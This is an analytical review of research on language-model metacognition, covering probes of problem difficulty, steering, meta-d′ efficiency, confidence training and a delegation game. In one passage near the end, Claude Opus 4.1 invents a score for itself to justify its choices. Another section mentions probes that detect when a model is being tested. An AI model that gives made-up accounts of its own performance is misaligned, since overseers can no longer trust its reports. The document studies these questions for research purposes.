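In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared problems with difficulty labels based on people's results to problems with labels based on language models' results on a public leaderboard.

| Problems | Source of the labels | Best rank correlation |
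|---|---|---|
| AMC (school mathematics competitions) | People | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | People | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | Language models | 0.58 |

Model size made little difference on the AMC problems, where even a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.82. In Lugoloobi and Russell's fitted curve, the gap to a perfect score is proportional to $N^{-0.045}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model a hundred times larger would close only about a fifth of the gap, since $100^{-0.045} \approx 0.81$.

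These results suggest that the strong signal is public difficulty, meaning how hard a problem is for people, rather than how hard it is for the model. A very small model presumably fails most competition problems, so nearly all of them would be hard for it. Yet the difficulty ranking read from its activations is almost the same as the ranking from people's results.

The weaker GSM8K result doesn't establish that models represent their own difficulty poorly, because the GSM8K labels pool the results of many other models and so measure public difficulty too. Grade-school problems also probably cover a narrower range of difficulty than competition problems, which would lower the correlation regardless of who supplied the labels.

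Lugoloobi and Russell then followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, through reinforcement learning that raised its accuracy on a standard test from 64.7% to 76.2%. They trained new probes after every step. The AMC probes stayed about as good or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their score in the early and middle layers. After they removed the general trend over training, accuracy was still higher at steps where the AMC probe was stronger and slightly lower where the GSM8K probe was stronger.

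They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the signal of human difficulty. The signal persisted while the model's ability changed, which again fits public difficulty better than own difficulty. But a signal of own difficulty would also have persisted if training made every problem easier without changing their order of difficulty, which could have happened here. The study also followed only one training run of this model, and successive steps of a run are not independent evidence.

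A follow-up paper, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removes the main confusion by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. The second label is now the success rate of the model whose activations the probe reads. The researchers also predicted both labels from the text alone using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to distinctive ones. The table shows rank correlations, with GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings.

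| Predicting | From | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | Activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for people | Word counts | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate | Activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate | Word counts | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A crude word count provides most of the information about human difficulty that the probe does. The model's own success is harder to predict, and becomes harder still when the model reasons for longer. Part of that drop in predictability may be noise, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five attempts, which makes the problem look identical to one it always solves. Problems with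 such high success rates become more common as the model improves.

GPT-OSS's activations do seem to contain some information about how hard tasks are for the model itself. At every effort setting, probes trained on its successes predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did. This comparison controls for how hard the tasks are for people but not for how hard they are for language models in general, and the latter control made a large difference to the self-ratings in *Beyond Confidence*. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether another model's activations would predict the same failures.

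An outside program can still use the signal. The researchers used it to send each problem to the model with the best predicted balance of success and cost, and matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort on one mathematics benchmark for about 70% less money. The models did not make these choices. GPT-OSS also wrote longer traces on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily, so it did not seem to be using the signal to save effort.

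### Steering along the difficulty direction

If the direction a probe finds affects the model, pushing the activations along it should change what the model does. Lugoloobi and Russell tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, shortened the answers and led the model to write more Python code, while steering towards "harder" mostly lowered accuracy.

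In one of Lugoloobi and Russell's examples, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it ran out of space. When steered towards "easier", it wrote some code and reached the correct answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from breaking such loops, which other changes to the activations might also do. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with a random direction of the same size, and they note that the effect may be specific to this model.

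The experiment does not meet test 4 either. The model's chance of success changed, but the researchers did not ask the model for a judgement, so they could not check whether its judgement would have changed too.

Ishraq and colleagues got a different result using a probe that predicts how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B will spend on a problem. At one layer, they shifted the model's activations far along the probe's direction (two standard deviations). Probes on later layers then predicted roughly 20% more or fewer tokens, depending on which way the activations were shifted, but the length of the reasoning did not change. They preregistered this test, though they tried only one layer and one size of shift. At least under those conditions, they could read difficulty from the activations but found no sign that the model used it to decide how long to reason.

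### Attention heads and confidence across layers

Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce the difficulty signal. They used olympiad-style problems with human difficulty levels and focused on the last layer's *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. They left only one head on at a time and measured how far its output pointed along the probe's difficulty direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, four heads responded most to easy problems and four others to hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear pattern.

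Doubling the output of the "hard" heads and nearly silencing the "easy" ones raised the probe's estimate for the easiest problems from 2.7 to 3.8. This test is close to circular, because the researchers had selected those heads for their effect on the probe's estimate, so they repeated it with new problems and a separately trained probe. In Qwen, pushing the selected heads towards "easy" lowered the estimate by 0.135, less than the 0.370 drop from doing the same to random heads. Pushing towards "hard" also lowered it slightly. In a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the selected heads had a larger effect than random ones, with the push towards "easy" lowering the estimate by 0.653, against 0.073 for random heads.

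The effects on behaviour are inconsistent. In the original test, making easy problems seem harder shortened Qwen's answers by up to 15%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the model giving up early. In the repeat, making problems seem easier shortened them by 108 tokens. The heads evidently affect what the model writes, but these results don't establish that they do so by representing difficulty.

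Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, measure something closer to the work of answering. Researchers can stop a model partway through its layers and convert the activations directly into token probabilities, to see what it would have written at that point. With many models this gives little but noise until the last layer. HyperLens first passes the intermediate activations through the last few layers of the network, which makes differences in confidence easier to see. The confidence $C_k$ at layer $k$ is the probability on the most likely tokens, averaged over the output. The *refinement area* adds up the missing confidence from the layer $i_0$ where confidence begins to climb:

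$$\Omega = \sum_{k \ge i_0} (1 - C_k)$$

If a model's confidence is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 over three layers, the area is 0.65, which is the sum of the gaps between each confidence and 1. Confidences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 give a larger area of 1.5 because the model settles on its answer later. Across eight models, the area was nearly always larger on hard tasks than on easy ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 1.78 on easy coding tasks and 3.05 on hard ones.

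Lu and colleagues call this cognitive effort. But their easy and hard tasks come from different datasets, such as one-line snippets of code and full programming problems, which differ in much more than difficulty. For each model, they also chose the number of extra layers that gave the largest gap between easy and hard tasks. They did not check whether the area was larger on the problems a model failed. Even if it were, HyperLens would not show that the model registers its slow convergence on an answer, which is a by-product of answering.

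Two models became less accurate after further training on example answers. The researchers attribute this to "blind confidence", in which a model skips a necessary period of low confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the area per token rose on mathematics and coding. The researchers then used the total area over the whole output, which falls whenever a model writes less.

Output length also distorts measurements of how activations change during reasoning. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, traced the path of the activations from token to token and measured how direct it was. Longer paths are less direct, and this alone made harder problems seem to produce less direct paths. After a correction for length, harder problems had more direct paths. In programming, the corrected link was clear in reasoning models (a median correlation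 of 0.41) and absent in comparable ordinary models (−0.04). Probes on the prompt did not show this contrast, so a model can process hard problems differently even if their difficulty is no easier to read from its activations beforehand. The difficulty scores pooled the results of 32 models, so this finding too concerns public difficulty.

### Self-assessment or wording

Li and colleagues report five "functional metacognitive states" besides self-assessed capability, each produced by a pair of contrasting instructions. For computational effort, one instruction began "Answer immediately" and the other "Take your time". In a 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was 100% accurate at the first layer.

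A program that searched the prompt for the word "immediately" would also be 100% accurate. Li and colleagues did not run such a baseline.

The researchers give several reasons to think their probes detect more than the wording. The probes, trained on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, also worked on a new set of factual questions, with an average accuracy of 81% in the Qwen models. This rules out a detector tied to one kind of question, but not a detector of the instructions, because the researchers added the same instructions to the new questions. Some states also became readable only gradually through the layers. For example, accuracy for the intended audience (a PhD researcher or a five-year-old) rose from 64% at the first layer to 99% at the 31st. But the probe reads only the last token, and information about earlier words may take several layers to reach it.

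The steering results are harder to dismiss. Steering a 14-billion-parameter model towards higher self-assessed capability raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 25% to 44%. Steering along the effort direction in the 30-billion-parameter model shortened its output by 28%, while accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. The audience direction had almost no effect, although it was easy to read from the model's activations, so the directions at least differ in their influence. Adding all six directions at once shifted five of the six behaviours in the 30-billion-parameter model as predicted.

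The combined experiment used only 16 questions. All four accuracy figures also match scores out of 16 (4, 7, 13 and 14 correct), so the improvements may be only three more correct answers in one case and one more in the other. If the effects are real, they show that these directions influence behaviour, but a representation of an instruction would do the same. Telling a model to answer immediately shortens its output, so adding the activations associated with that instruction should too. A self-assessment would have to vary between problems under the same instructions, and be lower on the problems the model goes on to fail. Li and colleagues did not test this.

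*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how much wording can affect probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A standard probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests when they were rewritten in the format of a benchmark. Training on examples in which format and purpose varied independently reduced this error to 7.2%. Li and colleagues could use the same method to separate the states they studied from the instructions.

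### Controls from the text and from other models

Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the input text shows how much the network's activations add to the prediction. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. They improved the prediction of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. The larger gain makes sense because the activations produce that decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

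However, word counts are a weak control because a language model can extract far more information from a question than word counts capture. Another model's activations are a better control. Ishraq and colleagues trained probes on the activations of four models, including Qwen, to predict how long Qwen would reason. All four probes reached correlations between 0.77 and 0.79, so Qwen's own activations gave no noticeable advantage.

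Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the control to correctness. They used three models of similar size and five sets of questions, and trained probes on each model's activations to predict which questions that model and the others would answer correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than another model's did. But the models' correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that was right about one model would usually be right about another.

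The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than other models' activations did in all nine comparisons, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model's score and a perfect one. They had no advantage on mathematics. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found a similar divide with probes that read only the question. The probes predicted correctness well on factual questions, but Lugoloobi and colleagues report that they reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K.

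The factual advantage is small, but it is the best evidence from probing that a model can pass test 2, because each model had it when predicting itself. It appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and then grew, which is consistent with it coming from looking up a fact. Still, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict many models' successes and found that it predicted other models no worse than itself.

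A different control checks whether a probe reads anything about the current attempt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates an AUROC into comparisons between attempts at the same problem and comparisons between different problems:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. Most studies use one attempt per problem, which makes $\lambda$ zero, so their scores don't measure whether a probe can tell how an attempt is going. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that reads the activations four tokens into the reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, about chance. Reading the activations after 512 tokens gave no better result within a problem.

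This doesn't show that the probe measures only public difficulty, because a model's own difficulty on a problem is also the same for every attempt, and a probe that measured it perfectly would score 0.5 within problems. The probe lacks information about the progress of a particular attempt. Such information may exist elsewhere. A probe that Bulut designed to detect it found a small amount, mostly in three problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, reports a within-question AUROC of 0.740, though from only 73 pairs of attempts.

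The table shows which controls each study used for its main result.

| Study | What the researchers compared or predicted | Text control | Other model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Difficulty for people or for other models | No | No |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Difficulty for people, own success | Word counts, length | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Difficulty levels set by people | No | No |
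| Lu and colleagues | Easy and hard datasets | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Which instruction the prompt contained | No | No |
| Ishraq and colleagues | Qwen's reasoning length | Word counts, surface features | Yes |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Own correctness | A text-embedding model | Yes |
| Bulut | Own success | Question features, and attempts at the same problem | No |

Even the factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found need not involve monitoring. If a model has stored a fact, retrieving it will produce different activations from a failed search, and a probe can learn the difference. Carruthers's reply about the monkeys relied on the same ambiguity. Probes may also be detecting the spread of the answer probabilities. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when a model's physics answers would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was only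 0.033 higher than that of a simple predictor based on that spread, a difference well within the margin of error.

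## How reported confidence is scored and what training changes

A probe may find information about a model's chances of success that the model never reports. Chatbot users see only the report, such as "I'm 90% sure", so researchers also need to know how informative such statements are. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the starting point for this work, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models could distinguish questions they answered correctly from questions they got wrong. Among other methods, they asked models whether their own answers were true and trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would succeed.

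Steyvers and Peters report that when models put their confidence into words, it follows accuracy less closely than token probabilities do, and that models tend to be overconfident.

### What a raw score mixes together

A model's confidence ratings depend on its ability at the task, its tendency to report high confidence, and how well it monitors its answers, but only the last of these is metacognition.

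A model's willingness to sound sure affects its calibration more than its sensitivity. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training on human preferences encourages overconfidence, because people tend to prefer answers that sound confident.

A model can score well on simple measures of agreement between its stated confidence and its results just because it answers most questions correctly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asked models trivia questions and, in separate sessions, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its results 91% of the time, the best of three commercial models. But it answered 93% of the questions correctly, so always saying yes would have matched 93% of the time. After a correction for how often each model said yes, Gemini ranked last of the three.

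A general tendency to sound sure doesn't change AUROC, but ability does, as Fleming and Lau stress. Correcting for ability requires a theory of how ability relates to confidence.

### d′ and meta-d′

Signal detection theory describes choices between two options, such as whether a film review is negative or positive. It assumes that each review produces internal evidence, $x$. Values of $x$ for negative reviews follow one bell curve, and values for positive reviews follow another with a higher mean. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their means, $d'$, measures ability at the task. The model answers "positive" when $x$ is above a criterion, $c$.

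Researchers estimate both numbers from the hit rate $H$ (the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (the share of negative reviews that it calls positive):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes −1. If a model labels 84% of positive reviews and 16% of negative reviews as positive, its $d'$ is 2 and its criterion is 0.

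Evidence far from the criterion is stronger than evidence close to it. An *ideal observer* uses all of this information by basing its confidence on the distance. Its AUROC still depends on $d'$. With a $d'$ of 1 and no bias towards either answer, it gets 69% of the reviews right and has an AUROC of 0.66. With a $d'$ of 2, it gets 84% right and has an AUROC of 0.80. Both observers monitor themselves as well as they can, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from ability.

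*Meta-d′* is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the ones observed. Suppose a model has a $d'$ of 2.0 but an AUROC of only 0.69. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.2 would also score 0.69, so the model's meta-d′ is 1.2. Its *metacognitive efficiency* is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1.2}{2.0} = 0.6$$

The model's confidence ratings carry 60% of the information available from its answers, measured in units of $d'$. Researchers fit the full distribution of ratings, not just the AUROC.

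The method assumes that the evidence $x$ has a single dimension and follows two bell curves with the same spread. It works only if these assumptions are roughly true and there are many trials. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, recommend it for language models but point to recent findings that efficiency is not fully independent of ability or overconfidence. Liu and colleagues describe alternatives based on information theory, which rely less on the assumptions about $x$.

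Like AUROC, efficiency depends on the mix of questions. A language model computes the same answer probabilities every time it reads a given sentence, so most of the spread in $x$ must come from differences between sentences. A model could have high efficiency even if its confidence reflected only how ambiguous each sentence is to any reader, so a good score helps with test 1 but not with test 2. Researchers could check for this possibility by recalculating the efficiency with another model's confidence ratings instead of the model's own.

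Efficiency doesn't help with test 5 either. An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence that determined its answer. Fleming and Daw call this a first-order model. A system with no second-order processing could therefore match the ideal observer's efficiency of 1. A score above 1 would require evidence that the answer did not use, but a model could get such evidence by processing the problem again after answering.

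### Efficiency in language models

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, each with 10,000 or 20,000 sentences. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table gives efficiency, with meta-d′ and d′ in brackets.

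| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (2.77 / 3.24) | 0.69 (2.25 / 3.24) | 0.90 (2.94 / 3.27) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (2.00 / 2.31) | 0.65 (1.65 / 2.52) | 0.77 (1.77 / 2.30) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (2.35 / 2.84) | 0.71 (0.89 / 1.26) | 0.69 (0.86 / 1.24) |

The last row shows why the correction matters. By meta-d′ alone, GPT-5 monitored itself more than two and a half times as well as the others. But it was also more than twice as good at finding missing words, and the remaining differences in efficiency were too uncertain for Servajean and Servajean to call them practically significant. On the first task, GPT-5's ratings were clearly more informative than DeepSeek's even though the two models judged sentences equally well, so ability can't explain the difference. Reasoning could, since GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek ran with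 its reasoning mode off.

The rating scale also affects the result. Dai (2026), as cited in Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), found that using a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 substantially changed how well ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to give round numbers. A model that writes only 80, 90 or 95 leaves out most of the detail it could have reported. On the missing-word task, Mistral used essentially two of the five available ratings.

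An earlier method, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, produces a very similar ratio. They converted eight sets of multiple-choice questions into two-option questions and found average scores of 0.32 for Llama 2, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4. The scores depended more on how they obtained the confidence figures than on the model. When they asked GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number, it scored 0.36. When they instead calculated confidence from how often a model's answers agreed over repeated runs, GPT-4 scored 0.72 and even the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 0.60, although these higher scores don't measure the confidence that the models report.

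Wang and colleagues take the stability of their scores as evidence that they have separated monitoring from ability. GPT-3.5's score for directly stated confidence stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 on subjects from mathematics to medicine. Eight separate estimates should have varied more than this by chance, since Servajean and Servajean's estimates had margins of error of about 0.06 with 10,000 sentences. The fitting procedure may be holding the score nearly constant.

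### Caution when errors cost more

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean removed the confidence ratings and instead told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A model that takes its uncertainty into account should give the risky answer only when the evidence for it is strong, which would move its criterion.

GPT-5's criterion moved away from the risky answer on every task. On the speech-or-writing task, it was −0.13 with no warning, −1.21 when one answer was risky and 1.00 when the other was. With a $d'$ of about 2.3, the shift to −1.21 means GPT-5 avoided the risky answer on about half of the sentences where that answer was correct, up from about 15%. The other two models usually moved in the same direction, but by less, and in two of the comparisons they showed no significant change.

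A model could also avoid a risky answer by switching some answers at random. That would lower $d'$, because it would switch clear cases as often as doubtful ones. In 19 of 27 comparisons, $d'$ did not change significantly, so the models seem to have switched their answers mostly on doubtful sentences. This is some evidence that they use graded information in their choices, as test 3 requires. But they can do this without representing their own uncertainty, by moving the threshold on a single first-order signal. Carruthers similarly argued that a weak memory could make a monkey decline a test.

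### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's battery replaces ratings with decisions. It contains 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of these areas, 20 models answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The main score is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

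Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, 39 percentage points. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept almost all of their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct.

Accuracy and the withdrawal score were almost unrelated across all the models, with a correlation of 0.16. Cacioli nevertheless describes the rankings for accuracy and monitoring as largely inverted, because some of the most accurate models scored poorly on monitoring.

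The score is also not corrected for ability or for willingness to sound sure. A model that keeps every answer may be unable to tell which ones are doubtful, or it may be able to tell but keep them because they are still more likely right than wrong. Accurate models also make few errors to judge them by. On a number-comparison task, Sonnet's difference was 93 points, but it got only two of the 88 questions wrong. Without that task, its average would fall from 39 points to 26.

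### Comparison with people

Steyvers and Peters compare these findings with research on people, who also tend to be overconfident. In one experiment they describe, by Cash and colleagues (2025), people's and models' confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But Cash and colleagues measured this with AUROC and did not control for accuracy, so differences in ability could have hidden a difference in how well people and models monitor their own answers.

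Steyvers and Peters also note that when models interpret a statement such as "she thinks it will probably rain", they are worse than people at separating the speaker's belief from their own. A model with this weakness might also confuse public difficulty, or how hard a question is for others, with how hard it is for itself.

Feedback can make people better calibrated, but there is no evidence that it improves their sensitivity, which is their ability to separate their right answers from their wrong ones. In models, training improves both. Steyvers and Peters suggest that relatively fixed mechanisms limit human sensitivity. If a model's sensitivity can improve while its knowledge stays the same, either the model already had information it was not reporting or the training supplied new information.

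### Training models to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn from such training. They used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models had to answer without reasoning. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct option and treated this as its accuracy on the question. Then they added a small set of trainable weights and a probe at the end of the network, and trained both to predict that accuracy before the model answered. They tested the result on topics left out of training, such as ophthalmology after training on pharmacology and surgery.

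Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence measured by a probe of the models' activations had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Because the two figures use different measures, comparing them exaggerates the effect of training. Some of the information may have been readable from the activations before training.

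The researchers then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated a model's answer probabilities are. For a question with $M$ options and probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$K = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct. The table shows confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency. A positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

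| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A new category of arithmetic | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | New topics in the same subject | −0.12 |
| Science or medicine | All subjects | −0.13 |

Confidence followed accuracy only when the test questions resembled the training questions. The new arithmetic category, easy multiplication, was close to the easy addition and harder multiplication used in training, while ophthalmology is much further from pharmacology. Yax and colleagues found the same pattern for individual questions. The less a question resembled those used in training, the closer the trained confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy.

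During training, the models' confidence also came to track consistency before it tracked accuracy. On science and medicine, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early and then stayed stable. With further training, the models learned their accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to new topics. On arithmetic, confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy for only a very short time.

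The model's final activations determine its answer probabilities, so a probe at the end of the network might just be reading the answer. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, but on arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy noticeably better than it followed consistency. Predicting accuracy therefore seems to depend on later layers.

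### Errors a model makes every time

Consistency can't reveal an error that a model makes reliably. For example, if a model picks Sydney every time a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, its answers are perfectly consistent even though the correct answer is Canberra.

| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% Canberra, 1% for each other city | 0.97 | 0.88 |
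| 97% Sydney, 1% for each other city | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% for each city | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that judges its chances by consistency has to give the same confidence in the first two cases. If it is right on 80% of the questions it answers this consistently, its best estimate is about 0.78 for all of them. It would be well calibrated on average, but its confidence wouldn't show which of these answers are wrong. Asking the question again wouldn't help, because the model would nearly always answer Sydney.

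Qwen3.5-9B behaved like this on medical questions. Its trained confidence was high on many questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a "first-person" form of metacognition because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They call accuracy tracking "third-person" because the model learns how well it does on a topic much as an outside observer would, just as a person might learn from past exams that they are weak at geometry. On arithmetic, however, the added weights may instead have learned to do some of the calculations. The network could then find the right option and detect when the original model's top choice is wrong.

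The "first-person" label is less well supported. Consistency is a by-product of answering, so using it would count as functional metacognition but not algorithmic metacognition. The researchers also did not test whether one model could predict another's consistency equally well. Models are probably more consistent on well-known facts than on obscure ones, and any model could learn to recognise the difference from the question. The trained network can no longer answer questions, so it predicts what the original version would have done. It may do this by starting to work out an answer as the original would and then using how concentrated the probabilities are, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

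### Transfer between ways of reporting confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence in words. They asked each model the same question several times and measured how often its most common answer appeared. They then used the accuracy of answers with similar agreement to set the confidence the model should state. If answers that appeared in seven out of ten attempts were right 60% of the time, the model would learn to state about 60% for such questions.

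On new grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its average calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain the gain. After training on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, its AUROC also rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.67 to 0.73 on questions about common misconceptions, but its calibration error on the misconception questions grew from 0.10 to 0.18. The training targets may explain this increase, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time.

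The researchers also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This made them better at comparing questions but no better at rating single answers. Training on ratings did not reliably improve comparisons either. That is surprising if both tasks draw on the same estimate, because a model that can accurately rate its chance of being right on each question should also be able to tell which chance is higher.

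Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. The models may instead have learned to express one signal in two formats. The tasks also differ in timing, since a model rates its confidence as it answers but compares two questions before answering either. Training on both tasks together raised GPT-4.1 mini's average AUROC for ratings on the new subjects from 0.73 to 0.76 and also improved its comparisons. In Llama, it improved ratings but not comparisons.

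### Controls for heuristics

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses a different training method and more controls. The researchers made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original towards the copies that did best. A copy got two points for a correct answer it claimed to know, none for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and one for any answer it said it did not know. If only accurate claims about knowledge had been rewarded, a model could have scored well by answering everything wrongly and saying it knew nothing.

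They scored the models with a type 2 $d'$, which applies the earlier formula to the yes-or-no claims:

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = z\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})\big) - z\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

This corrects for how often a model answers yes but, unlike metacognitive efficiency, not for ability. All five models' scores rose, from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. Four of the models also became more accurate at the trivia, which may account for part of their gain. Better accuracy cannot explain the gain of the fifth, Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

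To test whether the models had learned only to answer one type of prompt, the researchers gave them a new instruction to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. The share of questions that Qwen2.5 3B either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong rose from 60% to 78%. This is better transfer than Steyvers and colleagues found between ratings and comparisons, although saying "I don't know" is much closer to the task the models had practised.

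Another test examined whether a model claims to know an answer because the names in the question are familiar. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then gave it the usual training on real trivia. Its score on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Invented facts are in principle an excellent control for public difficulty, because nobody has written about how hard they are. But the model's claims matched its results on only 49% of the questions, the same as if it had always said no. It must have said yes very rarely, and the 0.65 depends on those few replies.

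The researchers also found that the largest 10% of the changes to Qwen2.5 1.5B's weights produced about three-quarters of its improvement. They suggest there could be a specialised subnetwork for metacognition. A separate monitoring process would be relevant to test 5, but these changes could equally have strengthened the connection between an existing signal and the word "yes".

### Discovered or installed

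Trained confidence seems to combine information that the models already had with a learned way of reporting it. In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, models learned early to use the concentration of their answer probabilities, a signal that exists before confidence training. They also applied it to subjects they had not trained on, as one would expect if they were using information they already had. Even before confidence training, the probabilities that Qwen models gave to "yes" and "no" carried some information about their success.

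Training largely creates the link between a model's internal signal and the confidence it reports. If the link already existed, a model that had learned to rate its confidence should also have been able to compare its confidence across questions, but it could not. Matching confidence to accuracy depends even more on training, because researchers have to show the model its results on similar questions. A developer could therefore make a model's reported confidence on medical questions more accurate by training it on many of them, but should not expect the model to recognise its confident mistakes in law.

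This is enough for functional metacognition if the information is about the particular model. The training studies don't show whether it is, because none of them used another model's predictions as a control. *Generalized Correctness Models* gives a reason to doubt it, since the model trained there predicted other models' successes as well as its own. The most useful addition to Yax and colleagues' experiment would be to train one version of each model on its own results and another on a different model's results, then compare the two versions on unfamiliar topics, where consistency is the main signal left.

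## Choices that depend on knowing what one knows

A model that has learned to imitate people can state a plausible confidence figure for almost any question. Choices that affect a score are harder to fake. If a model earns points for correct answers and can hand questions to somebody else, sounding unsure doesn't raise its score. It does well only if it hands over the questions it would have got wrong. Researchers also study choices in monkeys, because monkeys can't report their confidence.

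One of Ackerman's experiments shows how unreliable language models' reports can be. Claude Opus 4.1 was shown a teammate's score on 50 practice questions, but not its own. When it explained its decisions about later questions, it sometimes made up a score for itself. It gave this score as 22% when it was about to hand a question to the teammate, and 64% when it was about to answer one itself.

### The Delegate Game

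The Delegate Game begins with a baseline test in which a model answers every question alone. Ackerman used 447 multiple-choice science questions and 500 short-answer factual questions, and also converted each set to the other format. The 17 models averaged 48% on multiple choice and 23% on short answers.

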